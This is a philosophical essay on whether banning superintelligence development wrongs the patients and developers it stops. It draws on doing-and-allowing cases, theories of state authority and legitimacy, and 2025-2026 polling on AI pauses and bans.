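In *Is There a Right to Immigrate?* (2010), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer describes a hungry man named Marvin who is walking to a market to buy bread. The market is open and people there are willing to trade with him. Another man, Sam, knows all this and stops Marvin by force. Marvin goes home with nothing and starves. Huemer thinks it obvious that Sam has done more than fail to help, and he uses the case against immigration restrictions. His argument runs roughly as follows:

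1. Marvin will starve without bread, and he would get it if nobody interfered.
2. Sam knows this and uses force to keep him from it.
3. Sam thereby harms Marvin and violates his rights, unless he has a very strong justification.
4. A government that uses force to keep people from willing trading partners does what Sam does.
5. So the government needs a justification as strong as Sam would.

Opponents of an AI ban can adapt the case by comparing patients to Marvin, developers to the traders and the state to Sam. Each premise needs some revision before the comparison holds.

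In Premise 1, the bread is already on the stall, but a ban on training applies before a model exists. The comparison, like the one with the jumper's net, therefore works better for models that laboratories already use.

Premise 2 creates a more interesting difficulty, because Sam uses force on Marvin, whereas a ban uses threats against developers. To match a ban, Sam should leave Marvin alone and threaten to lock up the baker if he opens his stall. Marvin walks freely to the market, finds the stall shut and starves. I doubt that many readers would think much better of Sam. But two people can now complain about him, the baker because Sam threatened him and Marvin because he had no bread. In Huemer's version, Marvin has both complaints, so readers can easily assume that the force is what makes Sam responsible for the starvation.

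We can check this by removing the force. Suppose Sam turns the signpost round, and Marvin walks in the wrong direction until he collapses. Sam hasn't threatened or touched anyone, yet his treatment of Marvin seems about as bad as before. Now suppose instead that Sam threatens the baker when Marvin already has plenty of food at home. Marvin has no complaint, though the baker's is unchanged. The LessWrong critic was right that force is neither necessary nor sufficient for harming a beneficiary, but this doesn't show that a ban leaves beneficiaries unharmed.

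Premise 3 claims that Sam harms Marvin and that he wrongs him. The second claim is easier to accept, and surely true. The first depends on whether Sam is the source of Marvin's starvation. Quinn and Foot disagreed on that question, and an example of a wicked man doesn't settle it. Huemer could reply that he needs only the second claim, since a government that wrongs people as gravely as Sam does has a lot to justify, whether or not its act counts as harm. That seems fair, and it fits the weaker version of premise 2, that taking away help that isn't yours to take away is harder to justify than not helping.

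People who object to premise 4 usually point out that Sam has no authority over Marvin, while a legislature may have a right to make rules for the people it governs. Sam also has no good reason to stop Marvin. Huemer considers one possible reason, that Sam wants to keep the price of bread down for his own daughter, who is going to the same market later, and rightly finds it feeble. Supporters of a superintelligence ban are worried about extinction. A closer analogy to their position would have Sam stop a baker because he thinks the baker's new oven may burn down the town. If Sam is right about that, Huemer's verdict no longer looks obvious.

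Miller's point about other options also applies to Marvin. If Marvin could reach a second market, Sam's behaviour would be outrageous but probably not fatal. Similarly, a ban in one country leaves patients with whatever developers elsewhere produce. Sanders and Casar want to remove this option too. Their bill directs the United States to seek agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. To the extent that this worked, it would reduce the risk of another country building the dangerous system, but it would also bring patients closer to Marvin's position.

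Suppose Sam pays the baker a large sum to stay at home, and the baker accepts, knowing that Marvin will starve. A government could likewise pay every capable laboratory not to build superintelligence. This would separate the patients' complaint almost completely from the developers', because the patients would lose exactly what they lose under a ban, while the developers would have nothing to complain about. Payment does change who must answer to the patients. The baker chose freely, so on Hart and Honoré's principle much of the responsibility for Marvin's starvation moves to him, although Sam remains responsible too because he planned it.

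Coercion therefore doesn't change whether a ban does, enables or merely allows harm to beneficiaries such as patients. The answer would be the same whether the state used threats, locked doors or a misleading signpost, so the word "forcibly" in premises 2 and 3 adds nothing to the patients' side of the case. Because the state made the threat, however, it can't shift responsibility for the patients' loss onto the developers who obeyed. Otherwise, coercion only adds a separate complaint, which belongs to the developers. Supporters of a ban must answer both complaints, since a researcher facing 20 years in prison is owed good reasons even if her model would have cured nobody, as is a patient who would have lived without the ban, even if every developer had been glad to stop.

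## When the would-be rescuer endangers other people

The firefighter, the divers at Waukegan and Huemer's bread sellers were easy to side with partly because none of them was going to hurt anybody. Premise 3 counts AI developers as rescuers of the same sort, but a rescuer can also kill people on the way. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot describes a party in a jeep racing to save five people from the incoming tide. A man is stuck on the narrow, rocky road ahead, and they can reach the five in time only by driving over him. If they stop, he will be safe but the five will drown. Foot thinks they must not drive on.

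Foot contrasts this with a case in which the lone man is in danger somewhere else, and the party leaves him to die because there is no time to save him as well. She thinks that is permissible. In both cases one man dies and five live, but the man on the road is in danger only from the jeep. In another of her examples, which is closer to medical research, people could make a substance that would save many lives, but the process would give off fumes that kill one person. Foot thinks it would be wrong to make the substance, even though the death would only be a side effect.

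Suppose the driver means to carry on, and a police officer parks her car across the road. Like Deputy Johnson, she uses her vehicle to keep willing rescuers from reaching drowning people, and the five die. Yet it is hard to see how she has wronged them. If the driver had stopped voluntarily, as he should have, the five could not have complained, because they had no claim to a rescue that required running over someone else. The officer only makes the driver do what he already owed the trapped man.

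Premise 2 could still be true. Stopping this driver belongs in the same category as stopping any other rescuer, and the five lose as much as William Ross did, but the officer has a much better justification than Johnson had. That justification has limits. If she could have dragged the man clear in a minute and let the jeep through, she should have done so, and she couldn't justify closing a second road that had nobody on it.

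The five might raise the objection in the essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* that the difference between doing and allowing doesn't matter to potential victims in the right way. Death is as bad for them as it would be for the man, and it is little comfort that the tide would kill them. The best answer is Quinn's point that a person's body must be his own. This protects the five too, since it would also be wrong to drive over one of them to save the man and the other four.

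### Letting others do wrong for a good result

People who accept the doctrine of doing and allowing may find it surprisingly hard to explain why the officer should step in. The driver would be committing an optimific wrong, an act that is wrong even though no alternative has better results. *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (Mogensen 2015) gives a plausible argument that we may let other people commit such wrongs.

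The argument compares two cases. In the first, a hiker is on the tracks in front of a runaway trolley, and his body will stop it before it reaches five other people. You could pull him off, but Mogensen argues that this would be wrong, since the five would then die, and so you need not do it. In the second, the hiker is on a footbridge and somebody is about to push him onto the tracks to stop the trolley. If you stand by, you again only allow one death that prevents five. The doctrine forbids the push, but you aren't the one pushing, so it seems to give you no more reason to protect him than you had in the first case.

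Mogensen says that to resist this, we would need a principle that we always have some reason to prevent a wrong act besides the harm it does to its victims. He thinks it would be a mistake to value preventing wrong acts in that way.

In *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, Segev tries to find such a reason. By deontological wrongdoing he means acts that are wrong because they break a moral constraint, such as the one against doing harm, and not because of their results. He imagines that you could give the person on the bridge a drink that would put him to sleep and make him forget his plan. It seems obvious that you should, but a constraint on doing harm can't explain why, because failing to offer a drink isn't doing harm.

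A constraint on *intending* harm does a little better if it also covers harm that you allow on purpose. It would then condemn a bystander who stands back so that the hiker's death will save the five, but not one who stands back out of laziness, which Segev finds odd. He doesn't conclude that we should let such wrongs happen, but leaves several options open, including the radical one that there are no such wrongs and consequentialism is right.

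Segev also argues that if there is no reason to prevent a wrongful act that produces the best outcome, then a legislature that aims to deter people rather than give them what they deserve should look only at results. One of his examples is Dudley and Stephens, shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy in 1884. The court rejected their defence of necessity, which on this view was a mistake as far as prevention is concerned.

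Suppose a legislature thinks AI developers are wronging people by exposing them to a danger they haven't accepted, but expects the results to be good on balance. If it lets the developers go ahead, it only allows harm, and for the sake of a greater benefit. If it bans them, it loses the benefit and, if premise 2 is right, does harm to the patients itself. The doctrine that was supposed to make a ban hard to justify would therefore also help justify doing nothing.

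This problem arises for people who think that advanced AI would probably do more good than harm, but that nobody has the right to risk everyone's lives to get it. Most supporters of a ban don't have the problem because they think the danger outweighs the benefits, and Segev agrees that bad results are a reason to prevent an act as well as a reason not to perform it.

Ferzan (2018), in *The Means Principle and Optimific Wrongs*, offers them a solution. She argues that the five on the tracks are not entitled to use a sleeping man as a shield, so a third party may wake or move him. This is close to what we said about the officer and the jeep, but it shows only that the officer *may* stop the driver.

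Sinclair (2016), in *Preventing Optimific Wrongings*, goes a little further. He agrees that we don't generally do wrong by failing to prevent wrongful acts that lead to better outcomes, but argues that in key cases it is wrong to stand back *because* the outcome will be better. A legislature that tolerated a wrongful risk for the sake of the cures would be doing this. A legislature that never considered the subject might not be, which looks like the same oddity that Segev noticed.

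It is also unclear how far either reply applies to AI. Ferzan and Sinclair mainly discuss victims who are needed for the rescue, like the man whose body stops the trolley. The man on Foot's road isn't needed for the rescue, and the people an AI accident would kill contribute nothing to the cure.

Lohmar (2025), in *Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties*, suggests that the duty not to do harm may work by weakening the reasons that good results normally give us, instead of adding an opposing reason. This would cover side effects too. The rescue of the five would then count for less in favour of driving on, and the officer would have less to outweigh. This seems the most promising of the replies for a ban, though it needs an explanation of why a duty that binds the driver should also weaken the officer's reasons.

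Lohmar adds that we ought not to prevent a violation of some duty by violating the same duty ourselves, a condition that opponents of a ban should like. If a ban breached the state's duty not to harm patients, the state couldn't excuse it by pointing out that the developers were about to breach theirs. So the state needs our claim that the five had no right to be saved in this way.

### From certain harm to risk

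Foot's driver knows that he will kill the man, whereas an AI developer at most thinks that her system *might* kill people. Some rescues are permissible even though they put people at risk without their consent. An ambulance speeding through a town, for example, puts every pedestrian in slight danger, but each of them is much more likely to need an ambulance one day than to be hit by one.

It is less clear that AI offers everyone such a good trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 5% chance of killing everybody and will otherwise produce new medicines. A cancer patient has a 10% chance of living another ten years without the medicines and a 60% chance with them. Accounting for the risk of catastrophe, building the system raises her chance from 10% to 57% (0.95 × 0.60). A healthy student has a 98% chance without the medicines and a 99% chance with them, so building the system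 lowers his chance to about 94%.

Suppose *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *s* is someone's chance of surviving without the system, and *t* is their chance of surviving with it if there is no catastrophe. The system improves their prospects only when (1 − *p*) × *t* is greater than *s*. Even medicines certain to keep the student alive wouldn't be worth the risk to him if *p* were above 2%.

The beneficiaries are also among the people in danger, which matters mainly for justifying the risk to them. The cancer patient could hardly complain that the developer had treated her unfairly, and Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery for a fatal condition fits her well. But the developer would also be putting the student at risk, and the patient can't consent for him.

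Showing that the gamble was in the student's interest would not be enough either. Susanne Burri argues in a thesis on permissible harm that each of us should have the primary say over what may be done to us, because we can shape our lives by our own ideas of what is good. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would improve her chances. It is hard to see why an AI developer should have more freedom than the doctor.

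Applied to every slight danger, though, this principle would prohibit ambulances and most power stations. A more plausible view is that people may impose small risks on each other as part of a practice that benefits nearly everyone, especially if they compensate for any damage. Wójtowicz, Dominiak and Wysocki discuss a rescuer who crosses somebody's land to reach a drowning person, and ask who should bear the cost of the apparent trespass. That question is sensible when the damage is minor, such as a trampled flower bed, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

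None of this gives us an exact threshold for acceptable risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe surely wouldn't make a life-saving project impermissible, and a 5% chance surely would if many of the people exposed to it had refused. Barnett rejects the idea that the possibility of extinction gives AI a different moral framework from the one we use for housing, medicine or war. But the complaint about consent doesn't need a different framework, since a neighbour could make the same complaint about the poisonous fumes in Foot's example.

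One possible defence for developers is that they would die in the catastrophe too, so they aren't asking anyone to take a risk they refuse themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that if you wouldn't turn a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five people, you aren't entitled to turn it onto a stranger. It doesn't follow that someone who *would* accept the danger may impose it on others, just as drunk drivers may not endanger other people merely because they endanger themselves too.

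A developer might also say that the system would do the killing, not her. Quinn describes a passenger on a train taking him to save drowning people. The passenger sees a man tied to the track and could stop the train, but lets it run on. Quinn thinks the passenger has killed the man, even though the passenger has done nothing, because the train is running on his behalf. A developer who keeps a dangerous system running because she wants the medicines seems to be in much the same position.

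The developer's best defence is that it is only steering a danger that already exists. Foot thinks a railwayman may switch a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one, because he diverts a threat rather than starting a new one. In the same way, we may divert a flood towards a place where fewer people will drown, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people.

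Someone who trains a superintelligence to cure cancer looks more like the person who starts the flood than a rescuer. She has a better defence if rivals are about to release something worse and her system would prevent it. Anthropic makes roughly this argument against pausing alone, but it mostly fails if a ban stops the rivals too.

### Three developers on a closed road

Suppose a ban covers every system with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, as the Sanders and Casar bill does. The ban stops three developers, Ruth, Neil and Joan, who all want to find new drugs.

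Ruth believes her system has a 5% chance of killing everyone. She has decided that the drugs are worth that risk and hasn't asked anybody else. Stopping her defends other people, much as the officer defends the man on the road. Losing the drugs is a real loss for the patients, but they had no right to get them by putting everyone's lives at risk.

However, Ruth may be dangerous partly because she is in a hurry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that safety work takes time, and that a developer who has too little time for it at one stage may build something that destroys humanity at the next. If haste is the problem, it justifies holding Ruth back until the safety work has caught up, so the restraint might not be permanent.

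Neil has tested his system carefully, outside reviewers have checked his work, and he reasonably believes that the system is safe. He is like a driver in fog who has good grounds to think the road is empty. If a man is lying on it, an officer who knows this may stop the driver, although the driver is blameless. According to Segev, our reason to stop the person on the bridge doesn't seem to depend on how responsible he is for his action, and would remain even if somebody had forced him into it. So Neil's good faith doesn't entitle him to go on, though it does count against treating him as a criminal for what he did before anyone warned him.

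Segev also finds it more appealing to talk people out of a wrong act than to make the act impossible, and places threats of punishment between the two. This is a reason for the state to show Neil its evidence first. Since he cares about safety, the evidence may be enough to persuade him.

Neither Neil nor the state can be sure whether his system is safe. If it is, the ban blocks a permissible rescue, and his patients lose a cure they could have had without endangering anyone. The state's position is much stronger if it has evidence, which Neil lacks, that his tests would miss the danger than if it merely distrusts AI companies.

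Joan sells software that plans chemistry experiments. The officials who enforce the ban know that it couldn't endanger humanity, but the ban's definition covers it because it can also speed up some AI research. Joan is like the driver on the second road, which has nobody on it but which the officer has closed too. The ban blocks a permissible rescue, so Joan's patients can make the full complaint that Ruth's patients can't.

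The state might answer that no workable rule would apply to Ruth but not to Joan. Foot mentions an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's in which people destroy someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. The owner has done nothing wrong and keeps his right to his property, but the emergency overrides it. Joan could be in the same position. The house was in the fire's path, though, and the state would need to show that an exception for Joan would also exempt developers like Ruth. The comparison fails if the definition is broad only because somebody drafted it carelessly.

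In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. His example was an epileptic whom others forbid to drive, who is owed compensation because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. He didn't extend this to someone who plays Russian roulette with unwilling people. Ruth is much closer to the roulette player. Joan seems to have a better claim to compensation than the epileptic, because her software isn't dangerous.

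### Research, work and profit

Each of these developers could also object on their own behalf, without mentioning patients. Scientists have a claim to pursue the questions that interest them, and people in general have a claim to choose their work.

The claim to free inquiry is strongest for thinking, arguing and publishing, and weaker for experiments that affect other people. Since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, researchers have been expected to get the voluntary consent of their human subjects, and few scientists regard this as an attack on free inquiry. If a training run might kill outsiders, they are much like subjects who never consented. So Ruth can't defend her training run by appealing to free inquiry, though she could still object to a law against writing about superintelligence. Joan's experiments put no outsiders at risk, so her claim is as strong as any other chemist's.

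The claim to work is a claim to choose among jobs that don't wrong others. It gives Ruth no right to this project, but it gives her employees a reason to ask for consideration. A firm can move into another line of business more easily than a researcher can replace fifteen years of specialised training, and the researcher may have had no say in how much risk the firm took.

Supporters of a ban sometimes point out that AI companies are after money, so it may seem generous to call them rescuers. Segev discusses a case with a much worse motive, in which someone turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one only because she wants that one person dead. Many people think it permissible to turn the trolley to save the five, and some think the evil motive makes it wrong. Even so, Segev finds that the more common reaction is that there is no reason to stop her. Victor Tadros thinks there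 is some reason to have a better-motivated person do it instead, but only a weak one. If wanting to kill somebody hardly counts against letting a rescue go ahead, wanting to be paid for it, as lifeguards and surgeons are, can't count for much.

Good motives don't help much either. Even if Ruth were giving her system away and living on her savings, she would still be putting the student in danger.

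Money matters more as a reason to doubt what developers tell us. A company that will earn billions if its system is safe has a strong incentive to think it is. This should make a legislature slower to accept Neil's assurances and more interested in what his outside reviewers found, provided their pay doesn't depend on their findings. A developer's profit motive doesn't affect what the state owes patients. If Joan's software would have saved a woman's life, she would have the same complaint about the ban whether Joan wanted to cure people or to get rich.

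## What a state's legitimacy changes

A laboratory is halfway through training a model that would help chemists find a new cancer drug. A saboteur could stop the training by breaking in and wrecking the cooling system, a rival firm could send men to threaten the engineers, or a legislature could make the training a crime. In this comparison, all three have the same evidence and the same sincere fear that the model will escape human control. In each case, the same patients would die without the drug.

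Most people would still object much more to the saboteur and the rival than to the legislature. Neither threats nor motive can explain this, because the rival and the legislature both rely on threats, and all three have the same motive. Unlike the other two, the legislature has legitimacy, or at least a claim to it. That might change what the legislature does to the patients, or it might only permit it to do exactly what the saboteur does to them.

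### Bailiffs and thieves

A thief who drives a car away steals it, but a bailiff who does so under a court order does not. The order has changed who is entitled to the car, and therefore what the bailiff is doing. Entitlement also matters in some accounts of blocked rescues. On Woollard's account, if a court had awarded Victor's car to Bob that morning, Bob would only have allowed Victor's death by driving it away.

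A legislature could use the same argument. If it can withdraw the laboratory's right to train the model on its chips, the laboratory is no longer entitled to offer the patients that model, and officials who stop the training don't stop a rescue that anyone had a right to carry out. Hall's view is the most compatible with this argument because he doesn't base the rules about denying resources on pre-political rights. The saboteur and the rival can't change anyone's entitlements, so they still stop people who had a right to continue.

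This argument is most convincing where nobody had a settled claim. When governments began to allocate radio frequencies, a broadcaster who was refused a licence had little basis for saying that the state had taken *his* frequency. The right to train a system more capable than any human may be just as unsettled. But the chips used for training are ordinary property, and people were generally free to do research on their own computers long before anyone proposed a ban.

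The argument also has an absurd implication. Suppose a statute gives the government every safety net in the city, and an hour later an official takes the net from under McMahan's jumper. The argument implies that the official has merely withdrawn the government's own aid. A statute can change entitlements in a way that matters here only if the legislature had good enough reason to pass it, and in that case the defense of the ban rests on that reason rather than on the change in entitlements.

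One argument for the other answer is that legitimate officials do many things that would be crimes if anyone else did them. An executioner kills the prisoner even when the sentence is lawful. Quinn, Bennett, Foot, and Barry and Øverland all classify an act without asking about the agent's standing, so each would put the saboteur, the rival and the legislature in the same category, though they disagree about which one. Many people also think that officials who lawfully pull down a house in a fire's path owe the owner compensation, which would make little sense if their authority meant that they had done nothing to him.

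The second answer seems right about the patients. It may be less complete about the developer, since a legitimate law can at least make taking her chips a lawful seizure instead of theft.

Permission doesn't always depend on legitimacy either. Any passer-by could have blocked the road in front of Foot's jeep, and a saboteur who knew for certain that a training run would kill everyone by morning would surely be justified too. Legitimacy matters most when people disagree about the danger, because then somebody has to decide whose judgement to act on. A saboteur would then face the philosopher David Estlund's question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

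### Raz on following reason better by obeying

Joseph Raz gave an influential answer to that question in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging each case themselves. A tourist crossing a glacier wants to get home alive, and she is more likely to do so by obeying her guide than by reading the ice herself. The guide's order also replaces her own judgement. If she only weighed it against her own guesses, she would bring back the mistakes the guide was there to prevent.

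AI developers already have a strong reason not to kill people. By Raz's test, a ban has authority over them if they would probably follow that reason better by obeying the ban than by deciding for themselves which systems are safe. This is hard to show when experts disagree so widely, and a legislature can't tell who is right by counting how many hold each view. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as humans permanently losing control. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with two of the most prominent people warning of the danger, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

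Raz also accepts that a government may have authority over some people and not others. One of his examples is an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety because she knows more about it than officials do. If the same holds for AI, a ban might have no authority over the developers it is meant to stop.

Knowing more about AI doesn't make a developer's separate decision reliable when many others are deciding too. Suppose ten laboratories independently judge whether an unsafe system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one builds it is about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. An expert who understands it has reason to accept a common rule even if she trusts her own judgement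 more than the legislature's. A common rule also helps a laboratory that would stop if its rivals did, the position Anthropic describes in its policy.

The 65% figure is too high if the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes, as people who read the same papers often do. A wrong decision by a single regulator also stops everybody, unlike a wrong decision by one of ten laboratories.

Raz's test gives different results for the three developers subject to the ban. Ruth, who would gamble with everyone's lives, would clearly act better on her reasons by obeying. Neil probably would too, if the state has evidence that his tests miss something. Joan's chemistry software endangers nobody, so obeying makes her worse at acting on her reasons, which include her patients' need for drugs. The ban may have no authority over her, unless her disobedience would encourage people like Ruth.

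Raz's account is less helpful to patients, because a ban on training doesn't order them to do anything. His account also doesn't require anyone to vote. If a panel of scientists judged AI more reliably than a parliament, the panel would have the better claim to authority on his account, and many people would find that unacceptable however good the panel's judgement was.

### Voting on a risk that experts dispute

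On the democratic view, coercive rules must be justifiable to the people subject to them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argues that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to endorse. When citizens argue about such fundamental matters, they may rely on science only where it isn't controversial. A legislature would break this rule if it based a ban on AI development on a 20% chance of extinction, but it could base the ban on serious researchers' disagreement about how large the chance is, since hardly anyone denies that they disagree.

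Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why disagreement gives people a reason to want a vote. They discuss whose values AI systems should follow, but their reasoning also applies to a state ban on AI development. If we knew which rule was right, we could justify imposing it by showing that it was right. Nobody can do that because reasonable people disagree, so giving everyone affected a say is meant to provide a political justification instead. Steingrüber and Baum think this works only if several conditions hold, the first being that the people concerned are actually coerced. It is doubtful whether an AI system's values coerce its users, but a threat of twenty years in prison clearly coerces a developer.

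The better case for a vote is that it is fair, not that it finds the right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and in a large enough electorate it is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 74% of the time if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 26% of the time if each has a 49% chance. Nobody knows whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong about a danger that divides the experts. They are also hardly independent, since many of them get their information from the same news stories. Steingrüber and Baum note that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves.

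Fairness may require more than a majority. Gerald Gaus argued that a coercive rule is justified only if every reasonable person has sufficient reason to accept it, and that otherwise people remain free to do as they like. This would let any reasonable opponent of a ban veto it. However, the healthy student in the earlier example could just as reasonably reject a rule that lets a developer take a 5% chance of killing him. Treating the developer's freedom as the default is fair only if her freedom doesn't endanger others.

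Jeremy Waldron's defence of majority voting seems to suit this problem better. He argues that when people disagree but need a common decision, a majority vote gives each person's view as much weight as it can have without giving anyone else's view less. A developer who loses such a vote can organise, run for office and try to repeal the ban, but the rival firm's victims have no such options against the firm. Patients can vote too, but someone with eighteen months to live gets little from the chance to win the next election, so a dying patient has a stronger complaint than most people on the losing side.

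### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for something like both kinds of justification. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and its results controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit organisation that works on extreme risks from technology, released the statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

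The signatories disagree about whether they have asked for a ban. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the institute's announcement, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but simply a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. For a laboratory that wants to begin work, the practical difference depends on how soon anyone could meet the conditions. A broad consensus could take decades because the experts are so far apart.

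The two conditions would make it more likely that lifting the prohibition was justified, but the Statement doesn't require them for imposing it. One defense is that a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban, but nobody can recall a superintelligence that has escaped control. This argument is strong if the chance of catastrophe is substantial, though repeal wouldn't bring back patients who died during a mistaken ban. On the democratic view, a prohibition also needs public support from the day it starts.

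### What the polls asked

The institute released a poll when it announced the Statement, and its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of the poll, which surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, that its supporters expected enormous benefits and that its critics warned of extreme risks. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. But Tegmark's 95% also includes the roughly 11% of respondents who would leave its development to normal business processes, and others with no firm opinion.

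The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives a fairer summary, reporting that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Since 30% chose never, only about a third of the sample wanted to wait for proof, as the Statement proposes. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll to support the 64%, but that poll dates from 2023 and asked about AI as a threat to humanity's future.

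Several polls in 2026 asked more directly about bans and pauses. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, and the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes the choices they were offered. In September, Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises a survey of American adults that Politico commissioned the same month.

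| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until proven safe; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required safety standards or an outright ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
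| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |

Support for a ban depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but preferred safety standards to a ban by three to one. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a superintelligence ban together, so the 68% support it found may include people who wanted only one of them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, partly because respondents expected medical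 and scientific breakthroughs.

Support for some kind of control is much firmer. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults in March whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it was not. In October, 64% told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

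The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) came closest to asking about the duty to help. In its survey, 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI, given the potential benefits, and 49.5% disagreed that creating it would be wrong whatever the benefits. The questions were about AI in general, so someone could consistently give both answers and still support a ban on superintelligence.

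A legislature could reasonably cite these polls for strict safety rules, and perhaps for a superintelligence ban if weaker rules weren't available. The polls give much less support to a ban on all advanced AI, and they don't settle who should decide. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports little agreement on who should regulate AI. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, which is closer to Raz's view than to the democratic one.

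A poll can't replace a vote, because respondents may not have heard the other side and aren't bound by the result. Even 68% support for a ban wouldn't by itself justify it to a developer who faces prison for violating it.

### Firms that decide for everyone

If a ban needs a public mandate, then arguably so does the decision to develop AI. In 2023, Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* criticized a handful of chief executives for deciding on everyone else's behalf that artificial general intelligence should exist. In September 2026, Senator Sanders said the public had had "virtually no input" into AI, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, said in the institute's announcement that nobody building these systems had asked humanity's permission, and added, "We did", though the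 institute had asked only 2,000 Americans.

Firms usually don't need a mandate. A restaurant can change its menu without holding a vote, even though the change affects every customer, because it is using its own kitchen and nobody has to eat there. A developer whose system might kill people who never use it can't justify its decisions this way, because people like the student in the earlier example can't avoid the risk by cancelling their subscriptions.

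A firm that holds back can better answer the objection that it is deciding for others, since it decides only about its own work. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it made a choice for its customers without consulting them, but other firms could still try to give them something better. That answer weakens as the firm's share of the field grows. If the only three companies able to build a system all decide against it, patients have no more say than they would under a ban, and they can't vote out the three boards. A legislature that restricts these firms may therefore have more standing to make the decision than the firms do.

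### When a state permits

A government that leaves developers alone might say that it merely allows whatever harm they do. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule rejected this kind of defence in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They argued that if executions deter enough murders, as some studies at the time suggested, a state that refuses to execute murderers is choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. In their view, individuals can mind their own business, but a government always has to choose among possible policies, and permitting something is one of them, so it can't defend itself by distinguishing acts from omissions. Carol Steiker replied that the distinction still applies to governments, because a state that executes someone kills him on purpose, while one that fails to prevent a murder does not. Her reply is convincing about executions, and it fits the common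 view that the social workers would have done a worse wrong by beating Joshua DeShaney than by leaving him with his father. But it doesn't show that failing to act needs no defence. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, a government that permits the training of superintelligence must justify the risk, just as a government that bans it must justify the lost cures.

The weaker claim that states have a duty to protect life supports much the same conclusion. American constitutional law mostly denies this duty, as *DeShaney* shows, but European human rights law recognizes it. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people living nearby, two years after an expert report had warned the authorities of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights did not need to find that Turkey had killed anyone to hold that it had violated the right to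 life by failing to do what was necessary to protect the residents.

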